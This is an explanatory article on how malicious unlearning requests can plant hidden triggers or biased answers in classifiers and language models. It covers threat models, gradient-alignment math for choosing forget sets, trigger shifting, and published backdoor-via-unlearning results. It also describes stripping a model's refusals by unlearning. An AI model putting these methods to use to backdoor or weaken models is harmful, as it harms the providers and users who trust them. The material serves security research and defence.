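# Malicious unlearning requests that plant hidden triggers or biased answers in language models

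## What is an unlearning request, and who could abuse one?

Machine unlearning is a group of techniques for changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain data. The computer scientists Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. An unlearning request is a demand that a model provider remove the influence of specific data, or knowledge of a specific subject, from a model it has already trained.

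A request to delete someone's data is easy to meet in a database, where the operator finds the row and deletes it. A large language model is a neural network that computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes these weights repeatedly until the network predicts text well. Whatever the network learned from one person's blog is stored in the same weights as everything else, so the provider normally removes it through a further round of training aimed at forgetting. Attackers can exploit this extra training because whoever chooses the data to forget has some influence over how the weights change.

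### Why providers remove data

Privacy law prompted most of the early research on unlearning. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have their personal data deleted if, for example, they withdraw consent or the holder processed the data unlawfully. This is one of the most frequently exercised data protection rights, according to the European Data Protection Board's report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026).

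Applying the right to a trained model is harder. Ireland's regulator asked the Board when an AI model counts as anonymous, among other questions, and the Board responded with a formal opinion (EDPB, 2024). A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), lists what regulators may impose on a developer who broke the rules. The measures range from a fine to erasure of the whole training set or the model itself, and regulators take into account proportionality and the possibility of retraining. Velli (2024) observes that deletion may be technically complex for models that have learned from the data, a problem that unlearning is meant to address.

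Some complaints come from copyright holders, such as The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), recounts the lawsuit and outlines how a removal service would work. A developer releases a model, people who suspect that the developer trained on their data submit requests, and the developer performs the unlearning and releases an updated version.

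Sometimes a company decides to use unlearning without any outside request. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning as a way to remove knowledge useful for biological or computer attacks from a model. They argued that a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't get that knowledge, because the model no longer has it.

These motives call for different kinds of removal. A person exercising a privacy right wants to undo the effect of particular documents, while a provider worried about weapons wants to remove a whole subject, including whatever the model learned about it from documents nobody listed. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have confused the two by calling both "unlearning", and would keep that word for removing a whole subject or behaviour. Most papers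 on attacks use it for both.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

In principle, a provider could satisfy any request by retraining the model from scratch without the disputed data. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that this is generally impractical because the provider must keep a complete copy of the training set, and because many modern networks have become prohibitively expensive to train from scratch. A provider with a steady stream of requests would have to retrain repeatedly.

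Exact unlearning means retraining a model, fully or in part, to get the result that training without the forget set (the examples whose influence the provider is removing) would have given. *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SISA, the best-known way to reduce the computation this takes. The model owner divides the training set into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions. When a deletion request arrives, the owner retrains only the model whose shard held the example. The owner has to set this up before training begins, and it suits a group of small classifiers better than a single huge language model.

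Approximate unlearning updates the existing weights to imitate retraining without the forget set. One formal definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, states how good the imitation has to be. Retraining and unlearning both involve chance, since a different random seed gives slightly different weights, so the definition compares probabilities. Take any set $R$ of possible weights. Let $P_{\text{retrain}}(R)$ be the chance that retraining without the forget set ends with weights in $R$, and $P_{\text{unlearn}}(R)$ the chance that the unlearning procedure does. For every such $R$ the definition requires

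$$P_{\text{retrain}}(R)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P_{\text{unlearn}}(R)+\delta$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, nobody could tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. One consequence surprises many readers: a correctly unlearned model may still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. If the retrained model could have worked out the answer from the remaining data, the unlearned model should too.

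This standard is mostly an aspiration for language models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point out that several methods with proven guarantees need the matrix of second derivatives of the model's loss, which is intractable to compute for models this large. Commonly used methods have no such proof, so providers judge them by test scores. Forget quality is any test score, on the forget set or on questions about it, that measures how well the model has forgotten that set.

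(A warning about words: when Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, write of an "exact unlearning attack", they mean that the attacker picks genuine training examples to delete. The provider in their experiments still unlearns approximately.)

### The unlearning objective

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Most approximate methods combine two losses:

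$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_f)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}_f$ for the forget set and $\mathcal{D}_r$ for the retain set. The retain set contains examples used during unlearning to keep the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. The first term falls as the model forgets, and the second rises if the model's behaviour on the retain set drifts. The provider chooses $\lambda$ to set how much that drift counts. The methods differ mainly in how they define the two terms.

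**Gradient ascent (GA)** reverses ordinary training. A language model with weights $\theta$ gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ some probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and ordinary training raises that probability for the training examples. GA minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

which makes the model less and less likely to produce the forget-set answers. The expression has no lower limit, and Zhang and colleagues found that GA on its own soon reduces a model to gibberish. Providers therefore add a retain term, usually one of these:

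$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The version on the left, called gradient difference, keeps training the model normally on the retain set while applying GA to the forget set. The version on the right penalises the model when its predictions on the retain set differ from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before unlearning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

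**Negative preference optimization (NPO)**, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, borrows from preference training, in which developers show a model a better and a worse answer and train it towards the better one. NPO drops the better answer and keeps the worse, treating every forget-set answer as dispreferred:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

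Like GA, it lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but its updates shrink as an answer becomes less likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly they shrink, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the updates become those of GA.

**Representation misdirection (RMU)**, from Li, Pan and colleagues' work on hazardous knowledge, leaves the answers alone and acts on the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. Writing $M_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for those of the original model, $u$ for a random direction and $c$ for a scaling constant, the two terms are

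$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big\|M_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big\|M_\theta(x)-M_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

RMU scrambles the model's internal processing of text like the forget set and holds it steady for text like the retain set. The later paper *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for shifting activations without regard to which features they encode, which can damage other knowledge stored in overlapping places.

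### Backdoors, triggers and how to count success

Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. The model does this well, except that it labels any review containing a certain odd phrase as positive, however angry the customer is. This is a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker has chosen and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase or pattern, and here it is the odd phrase.

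If a tester inserts the phrase into 200 negative reviews and the model labels 180 of them positive, the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. ASR is the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the model's performance on retained data and general benchmarks after unlearning. If the model still sorts ordinary reviews as accurately as before, its utility looks fine and the shop has no reason to look for a hidden phrase.

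Utility is usually measured as an average, which can hide damage in specific areas. When Li, Pan and colleagues applied RMU to a small open model, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its knowledge of virology and computer security dropped sharply.

Attack success rate (ASR) means different things in different papers, so the percentages from Liu and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues can't be compared directly. Liu and colleagues attacked image classifiers, and they count a success when the model assigns an image carrying the trigger to the class the attacker picked. Chen and colleagues attacked models that write out their reasoning before answering, and their attack involves no trigger in the test question. They count a success only if the final answer is wrong and a second language model, acting as judge, scores the reasoning's consistency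 with that answer above a set threshold.

### Requester, contributor and supplier

The weakest attacker is the **requester**, who can only submit removal requests. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assume that the requester cannot touch the weights or the training data and can ask only for the removal of subjects that the provider accepts as removable. Their requester tries to damage the model's knowledge of a subject that the request never names, such as a commercial brand or a medical concept, while sparing unrelated knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' study, the attacker poses as an ordinary user and tries to flip the model's answers to chosen questions and make its reasoning support the wrong answers.

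Attacks also differ in how much the requester must know about the model. A white-box attacker can see inside the model, while a black-box attacker can only query it. The white-box case is realistic when a company publishes its model's weights, as many do. Black-box attackers usually rely on a substitute model. Li, Zhu and colleagues use another model from the same family, and Chen and colleagues use one fine-tuned on comparable data.

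The labels "white-box" and "black-box" cover different amounts of knowledge, though. Chen and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and the whole training set, which is a lot for someone posing as a member of the public to know. Huang and colleagues' black-box attacker never sees the weights, but does learn how high the model's loss would be after the provider unlearned a candidate forget set, and uses that loss to improve the next candidate. Few real removal services would offer this feedback. This attacker also knows the unlearning algorithm and holds some of the training data, although Huang and colleagues report that the attack remains very effective when they relax either assumption.

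A **contributor** has also supplied training data, which is plausible wherever a model owner gathers data from its users. Liu and colleagues study two versions of this attack. In one, the attacker contributes only clean data, then works out which examples to withdraw and which trigger to use so that the withdrawal creates a backdoor. In the other, the attacker first plants a few examples containing a trigger, too few to have an obvious effect, and later withdraws other examples to make the trigger work. In both versions the attacker knows the unlearning algorithm, and in the main tests the attacker owns between a tenth and a half of the training set. It seems unlikely that anyone would own so large a share of the data for a language model trained on much of the public web.

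An attacker can also hide the backdoor in advance. In *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023), the attacker supplies "mitigation" samples that keep a backdoor from showing, then asks the owner to forget them for a plausible reason such as privacy. Exact unlearning wouldn't prevent this, because the owner would be retraining the model on the poisoned data without the samples that masked the backdoor. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) separates attacks whose removal requests contain only unaltered data from attacks whose requests are doctored. The first kind is harder for a provider to handle, because the requests contain no altered data for a filter to detect.

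The **supplier** runs the unlearning and releases the model. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a company or individual who takes an openly available model, claims to have removed some material from it, and publishes the result. This attacker has white-box access to the data, the model and the unlearning objective. They want the model to pass the usual tests of forgetting and stay useful, but give the supposedly forgotten answers whenever a trigger is in the prompt. The victims are the people who download the model and trust the claim. A member of the public filling in a removal form cannot carry out this attack, because it depends on rewriting the training objective, so the paper's results are not evidence about what such a person could achieve.

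An attacker might also want to remove a model's refusals or degrade its general performance, two aims that are easy to confuse. Developers guard against misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful questions. If an unlearning request made a model forget those refusals, the model would be as capable as before but more willing to help with harm. General degradation, which Huang and colleagues study in image classifiers, makes a model worse at everything. A provider's routine benchmarks would immediately reveal a badly degraded model, but could easily miss one that had only stopped refusing. Evidence that a request can achieve one of these aims is weak evidence that it can achieve the other.

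### Was the forget set ever in the training data?

The formal definitions of unlearning treat the forget set as part of the training set, and Huang and colleagues drew attention to the importance of this assumption. The unlearning procedure updates the weights using whatever examples it receives, whether or not the model was trained on them. A requester who can submit invented or altered examples therefore has far more freedom than one who must choose among real ones. Chen and colleagues also use this freedom. In one version of their attack, the attacker appends a short computed string to each example in the request, which generally works better than choosing from genuine training data.

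Chen and colleagues note that unlearning requests are difficult to verify without the original training data, and a company that has adapted somebody else's open model may never have held that data. Even a provider with a complete archive must decide what counts as a match, because an honest requester's copy of a photograph or article can differ from the stored one, and a slightly doctored copy can look just as innocent. The checks that Huang and colleagues tried could not filter out the malicious requests without also rejecting many honest ones.

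Checking whether the model trained on the submitted text makes little sense for some requests. When a provider removes a subject, the forget set is a sample of text about that subject, and nobody claims that the model trained on those exact passages. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that the requester give only a name and the provider's own model work out what to forget. This would keep out doctored examples, but it would not stop the requester whom Li, Zhu and colleagues describe, who submits only the names of permitted subjects. Even a perfect membership check would not stop a contributor who asks to withdraw data that really was in the training set.

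## How can deleting data teach a model something new?

Gradient ascent makes the answers in the forget set less likely without specifying what the model should answer instead. A model's probabilities add up to one, so when one answer becomes less likely, others must become more likely, and someone who chooses the forget set can sometimes predict which ones. A model also uses the same weights for many subjects, so an update aimed at one subject can change its answers on another.

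### Lowering one probability raises the others

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class and converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model does the same each time it chooses the next token (a word or part of a word), with thousands of possible tokens in place of the classes. The usual training loss for an example with label $y$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which equals $-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its slopes with respect to the logits are

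$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\neq y)$$

Gradient ascent moves up these slopes, in the opposite direction from ordinary training. If an ascent step of size $\eta$ acted directly on the logits, the forgotten label's logit would fall by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and every other logit would rise by $\eta p_k$. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) use this calculation in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* to explain why trying to unlearn one backdoor can create another.

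The other classes don't benefit equally. Suppose a model gives a news article a 70% probability of being about sport, 20% business, 7% world news and 3% science. One ascent step of size 1 against "sport" changes these to 59.7%, 28.1%, 8.6% and 3.6%. Business gains about four fifths of the probability that sport loses, and its higher probability gives it a larger push at the next step. Real unlearning changes the logits only indirectly, through the weights, so the shares won't follow this arithmetic exactly. But Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, similarly conclude that in text classifiers with several classes, the remaining classes compete and one eventually dominates.

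With two classes, any probability that "positive" loses goes to "negative". An ascent step on a review labelled positive lowers the positive logit by $\eta p_{\text{neg}}$ and raises the negative logit by the same amount. Ordinary training on the same review relabelled negative would move both logits in the same directions, but by $\eta p_{\text{pos}}$. Making the model forget that a review is positive therefore amounts to training it to call the review negative.

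The step sizes differ, though. Ordinary training slows down as the model learns the new label, because $p_{\text{pos}}$ shrinks. Gradient ascent speeds up, because $p_{\text{neg}}$ grows. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, identify the same problem in language models. The gradient of the ascent objective divides by each token's current probability, which puts the most weight on tokens that the model has already largely forgotten. (NPO's weighting is meant to prevent this.)

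### A worked example

Imagine again a shop that uses a model to sort customer reviews, and reduce the model to a single score:

$$s=c+w\,t,\qquad P(\text{positive})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $c$ measures how favourable the rest of the review is, $t$ is 1 if the review contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight the model attaches to the phrase. At first $w=0$, so the model gives a clearly favourable review, with $c=2$, a 0.88 probability of being positive whether or not it contains the phrase.

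A requester asks the shop to forget some favourable reviews, all of which contain the phrase. None of the reviews in the retain set contain it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that unlearning can change only $w$. The slope of the loss on a forget-set review is then $P(\text{positive})-1$, and each ascent step of size 1 gives

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\big(1-P(\text{positive})\big)$$

The first step lowers $w$ by 0.12. The steps then get larger, and the twelfth lowers it by 0.74.

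| Ascent steps | Score with the phrase | P(positive) with the phrase | P(positive) without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 12 | -1.82 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

After nine steps the model is almost evenly split on whether the reviews in the forget set are positive or negative, which a provider might accept as forgetting. But the objective doesn't make the process stop there. Three steps later the model gives the same reviews a 0.86 probability of being negative, and the phrase has become a trigger that makes the model classify a favourable review as negative.

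The retain term never corrects $w$. The slope of the retain loss with respect to $w$ is a multiple of $t$, which is 0 for every review in the retain set, so the slope is zero however heavily the provider weights the retain term. The version of the retain term that compares the model's predictions before and after unlearning doesn't correct $w$ either, because changing $w$ has no effect on reviews without the phrase. The results of the shop's routine accuracy tests will also stay the same unless the test reviews contain the phrase.

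The problem would remain even if unlearning could adjust $c$ as well as $w$. Ascent would lower both numbers, and the retain set would push $c$ back up but leave $w$ lowered, so the retain term would concentrate the damage in the trigger. It could prevent this only if the retain set contained correctly labelled reviews with the phrase in them, and the provider doesn't know the phrase. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Huu-Tien and colleagues (2026) treat unlearning in language models generally as a backdoor attack, carried out by forgetting, and a defence against it, provided by retaining. They try to strengthen the defence by adding random noise.

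If the model had instead been retrained without the requester's reviews, the phrase would not have appeared in its training data, so $w$ would have stayed at 0 and the probability at 0.88. By the formal definition of unlearning, the correct response to this request was to leave the model's treatment of the phrase unchanged.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, a single weight handles only the phrase. A real network processes the phrase with weights it also uses for other text, and the forget set resembles the retain set in many ways. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that this statistical dependence between the two sets often makes methods based on gradient ascent fail to unlearn at all. The overlap can also hinder an attacker, because the retain set may pull the trigger's effect back towards zero, or the effect may spread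 to reviews without the trigger, where ordinary tests would reveal it.

The requester in the example also has two advantages that a provider could take away. First, the phrase is in every review in the forget set and in none of the others. If the provider accepted only genuine training examples, the requester would have to find a feature that those examples share and the rest of the data lacks. Second, the provider, who chooses the number of steps, runs enough of them for the attack to work. If the provider happened to stop after six, the model would still class the triggered reviews as positive.

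The largest simplification is that there are only two possible answers. When a language model writes freely, the probability taken from one answer can go to a huge number of others, most of them useless to an attacker. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a "probability seesaw" in Meta's Llama 2. Unlearning first lowers the probability of the most likely token and raises that of the runner-up, which may itself reveal the sensitive information. If unlearning continues, the probability spreads over random tokens. In Gemma, Google's smaller open model, one token held nearly all the probability to begin with, and unlearning spread it over random tokens straight away.

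Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that the answer replacing a deleted one is often a paraphrase of it. They tested a small Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. For a question about which language one author writes in, NPO reduced the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06. The model's new answer was shorter but still named English, the fact it was supposed to forget. After plain gradient ascent, the model answered a question about another author's parents by repeating the word "always".

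So the two-class argument seems to apply to language models mainly when they choose from a short fixed list, such as sentiment labels, yes or no, or multiple-choice options, though this is an inference from the mechanism. To get a particular wrong answer in free text, an attacker needs some way to steer the update.

### How a request can change an unrelated answer

Call the ordinary loss on the forget set $\ell_f$ and its gradient $g_f$. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to every weight in the model. One ascent step of size $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta g_f$. Now let the attacker pick any input and the answer they want the model to give to it. Call the model's loss on that pair the target loss, $\ell_t$, with gradient $g_t$. The attacker wants the target loss to fall, because a lower loss means that the model is more likely to give their answer.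 To first order, meaning for small steps,

$$\ell_t(\theta+\eta g_f)\;\approx\;\ell_t(\theta)+\eta\,g_f\cdot g_t$$

The inner product $g_f\cdot g_t$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, unlearning makes the attacker's answer less likely; if it is near zero, unlearning has almost no effect on that answer; and if it is negative, each step makes the answer more likely. Gradient alignment means choosing forget data whose unlearning update points in the same direction as the update the attacker wants. That update is $-g_t$, so the attacker looks for data that make $g_f\cdot g_t$ as negative as possible.

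In the review example, the attacker's target is the label "negative" on a favourable review containing the phrase. At the start, the slope of the forget loss with respect to $w$ is -0.119 and the slope of the target loss is 0.881. The formula predicts that the first step will lower the target loss by 0.105, and it actually falls by 0.104.

The formula doesn't require the forget data and the target to concern the same subject. Two texts can have overlapping gradients because they share a format, a style or a few words, or because the model processes them with some of the same weights. The overlap can be too small to notice in any single document and still dominate the average gradient of the whole request. Suppose a request contains 100 documents, and each document's gradient combines a part of length 1 that is unique to that document with a part of length 0.2 in the direction the attacker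 wants. Each gradient then has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the attacker's direction, where 1 would be perfect alignment. The unlearning procedure averages the gradients. If the unique parts are all perpendicular to each other, their average has a length of only 0.1, while the shared part keeps its length of 0.2. The similarity rises to about 0.9, even though a reviewer who checked the documents one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them.

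Adding a retain term with gradient $g_r$ and weight $\lambda$ changes the estimate to

$$\ell_t(\theta')\;\approx\;\ell_t(\theta)+\eta\,\big(g_f\cdot g_t-\lambda\,g_r\cdot g_t\big)$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the weights after the combined step. The retain term protects the target answer only if training on the retain set would itself make the attacker's answer less likely. A retain set full of general text may have little bearing on one narrow question, in which case $g_r\cdot g_t$ is close to zero and the protection is too.

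The approximation holds for a small step, but unlearning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. The attacker also needs the model's weights, or a good substitute model, to compute the gradients. Chen and colleagues' attack on reasoning models, which selects its forget data by gradient alignment, is the most direct test of whether these limits matter.

Wang and colleagues used the same inner product for a different purpose. Their "G-effect" combines the gradient of an unlearning objective with the gradient of the model's loss on a given set of data, to estimate how much the unlearning harms performance on that data. They applied gradient ascent to Llama 2 with seven billion weights for about 60 steps, using 5% of TOFU as the forget set. The G-effect on the forget set dropped from about zero to -350,000, which indicates very strong forgetting. The G-effect on data outside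 the forget set was also negative and followed a similar course, so the damage there was about as large as the forgetting, or larger. Most of this damage occurred between steps 20 and 40. It was accidental and broad, so it confirms that unlearning gradients affect performance well beyond the forget set, but doesn't show that anyone can use them to produce a chosen answer.

The spillover sometimes helps defenders. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that unlearning one backdoor in a language model can also suppress others that the defender had not targeted and might not know about.

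### Trigger shifting

The best evidence that real networks can behave like the review example comes from experiments on removing backdoors, none of which involved a malicious request. The defender took a model with a backdoor and applied gradient ascent to texts that contained the trigger and carried the attacker's label, so that the model would forget the connection between the two. Zhao and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent moved the trigger's effect to a different class instead of eliminating it. They call this trigger shifting.

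Suppose a backdoor in the review model has given the phrase a weight of $w=6$, enough to make almost any review come out positive. The defender wants $w$ to return to 0, but ascent pushes it past 0. Once $w$ is below -2, both favourable and unfavourable reviews with the phrase come out negative. That is correct for the unfavourable reviews, so a tester who checks only whether the trigger still makes them positive will conclude that the repair worked.

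Zhao and colleagues therefore inserted triggers into test texts from every class. They used three text classifiers, built on the small language models BERT and DistilBERT and the seven-billion-weight Llama 2, and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence and an unusual sentence structure. Their proposed repair, robust gradient ascent (RGA), combines a penalty that weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds, a retain term that preserves accuracy on clean text, and a third term that keeps the weights from drifting too far.

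Chapagain and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind, with the same three types of trigger. They added two more language models of about seven billion weights, Mistral and Qwen2, and used three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), social media posts labelled for hate speech (HSOL) and news articles on four topics (AG News). That made 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. To create each backdoor, they inserted the trigger into 10% of the training texts outside the attacker's chosen class and changed their labels to that class.

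The two main reported measures are label flip rate and triggered accuracy. Label flip rate, a version of attack success rate, is the share of texts from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Triggered accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model classifies correctly after testers insert the trigger into each one. Of the two, only triggered accuracy can reveal trigger shifting, especially when compared with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data.

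The results for Llama 2 on film reviews, with sentence structure as the trigger, show how far the two measures can diverge. Because the attacker's class is "positive" and the test set is split almost evenly between positive and negative reviews, readers can work out the last column from the other two.

| Model | Triggered negative reviews classed as positive | Triggered accuracy, all reviews | Implied accuracy on triggered positive reviews |
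|---|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor | 93% | 53% | nearly 100% |
| After NPO | 6% | 67% | about 40% |
| After Chapagain and colleagues' repair | 20% | 79% | about 79% |

The retrained model's triggered accuracy was also 79%. NPO's model seems to have classed most of the triggered positive reviews as negative, which is what trigger shifting would look like, even though its flip rate was much better. The standard deviation of NPO's triggered accuracy across the three training runs was 14 percentage points, so some runs must have shifted much more than others. RGA can leave a milder version of the same imbalance. On BERT, with film reviews and a fixed sentence as the trigger, its figures imply an accuracy of about 96% on triggered negative reviews and 73% on triggered positive ones.

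Chapagain and colleagues call their own repair trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning (TICU). It never pushes the model away from a label. It takes a clean text $x$, makes a copy $x^t$ with the trigger inserted, and trains the model to treat the two alike:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TICU}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}+\lambda_3\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$$

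The first term is ordinary training on clean text. The second is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for $x$ and $x^t$, taken in both directions. The third penalises differences between the model's internal representations of the two texts, and the fourth penalises movement away from the starting weights $\theta_0$. The second term specifies what the prediction should be, so it doesn't leave open which classes gain the probability that others lose. If it brings the divergence for a pair of texts down to 0.02, for instance, then by Pinsker's inequality, inserting the trigger changes no class's probability by more than 0.1.

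TICU came closer to the retrained model's triggered accuracy than the best competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations. That competitor was RGA in 38 cases and NPO in the other seven. Plain gradient ascent was never the strongest, and the paper gives no figures for it, so the comparison doesn't establish how severe shifting is under the simplest method. Both new repairs failed badly in one case. With Mistral on news articles and sentence structure as the trigger, about 69% of triggered texts from other classes still went to the attacker's class after either repair, and triggered accuracy stayed more than 30 points below the retrained model's. (One entry in the results, for DistilBERT on hate speech, must be a mistake: a flip rate of 60% is incompatible with a triggered accuracy of 95% when half the texts are outside the attacker's class.)

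TICU also requires a rough estimate of the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues get this estimate by grouping the training texts and looking for small clusters with something unusual in common, but they didn't measure how often this detection step goes wrong. A provider facing a malicious request would have a harder task, because the phrase might have had no effect on the model before unlearning, leaving no backdoor to find.

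Other work suggests that gradient ascent doesn't always go wrong in this way. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, removed backdoors from CLIP, a model that links images with text. On the larger of two versions, gradient ascent cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 0.02% or less for all four attacks, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. One or two passes through the forget set were enough, and further passes often sharply reduced clean accuracy. The researchers attribute the early success to CLIP storing a backdoor in a direction among its weights that is largely separate from its normal abilities. However, they counted an attack as successful only when the model assigned a triggered image to the attacker's class, so a trigger that had shifted to another of the thousand classes in ImageNet, their test set,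 would have counted as removed.

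## Can a deletion request plant a hidden trigger in a classifier?

In experiments, a deletion request can plant a hidden trigger in an image classifier, provided the attacker also contributed some of the training data. Most of this work came before the attacks on language models, and Li, Zhu and colleagues list it as background to their own. In these experiments, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, so none of the results comes from a real company's removal service.

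Some attackers create a backdoor by having ordinary training data deleted. Others have the provider delete camouflage, extra data that was hiding a backdoor already in the model.

### Creating a backdoor by deleting clean data

In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, all the attacker's images are unaltered and correctly labelled. The unlearned model should still classify ordinary images correctly, and it should put any image with the trigger in the attacker's chosen class. The request should also be small, because a huge one would look suspicious. The attacker therefore chooses the deletions and the trigger to minimise

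$$\alpha\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_u(x),y\big)\;+\;\beta\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_u(x+\tau),y^*\big)\;+\;\gamma\sum_j\omega_j$$

Here $f_u$ is the model after unlearning, $\tau$ is the trigger and $y^*$ is the attacker's class. The first two sums run over a set of test images that the attacker holds. Each $\omega_j$ is 1 if the attacker withdraws image $j$ and 0 otherwise, so the last sum counts the deletions. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight each aim.

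Trying every combination of deletions would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues let each $\omega_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, which allows them to improve the selection using gradients, as in training. They alternate between adjusting the selection and adjusting the trigger, then withdraw the images whose $\omega_j$ is above 0.5. The trigger is a faint pattern added to the image, with a limit on how much each pixel can change.

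For this search, the attacker must predict how unlearning will change the model. This is easy with first-order unlearning, the simplest method in the study, which adds a small multiple of the forget set's gradient to the weights. The update is one step of gradient ascent with no retain term, so an attacker who has the weights can compute the result before sending the request.

Liu and colleagues tested three image networks (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2) on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and on 100 classes from the larger TinyImageNet. They tried three approximate unlearning methods and SISA, the exact method that retrains only part of a divided model. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with first-order unlearning. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy on clean images was 91.0%. The attack success rate (ASR) excludes images that already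 belong to the attacker's class.

| Attacker's share of the training data | Share of the training data deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy | ASR, random deletions and trigger | Clean accuracy, random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 1.8% | 89.3% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 84.8% | 83.5% | 2.0% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 92.3% | 78.9% | 1.7% | 85.2% |

The attack was somewhat weaker with second-order unlearning, which also uses the loss's second derivatives. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 64.7% to 80.9%, but clean accuracy fell less. On TinyImageNet, first-order unlearning gave an ASR of 54.5% to 79.3%.

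Liu and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable because it is below ten points in most cases. That seems fair for the smallest holding, where the model loses four points and random deletions alone would have lowered accuracy by nearly two. It is harder to accept for the largest holding, where accuracy drops from 91% to 79% after a request covering 4% of the data. A provider who saw that drop would probably investigate or restore the old weights.

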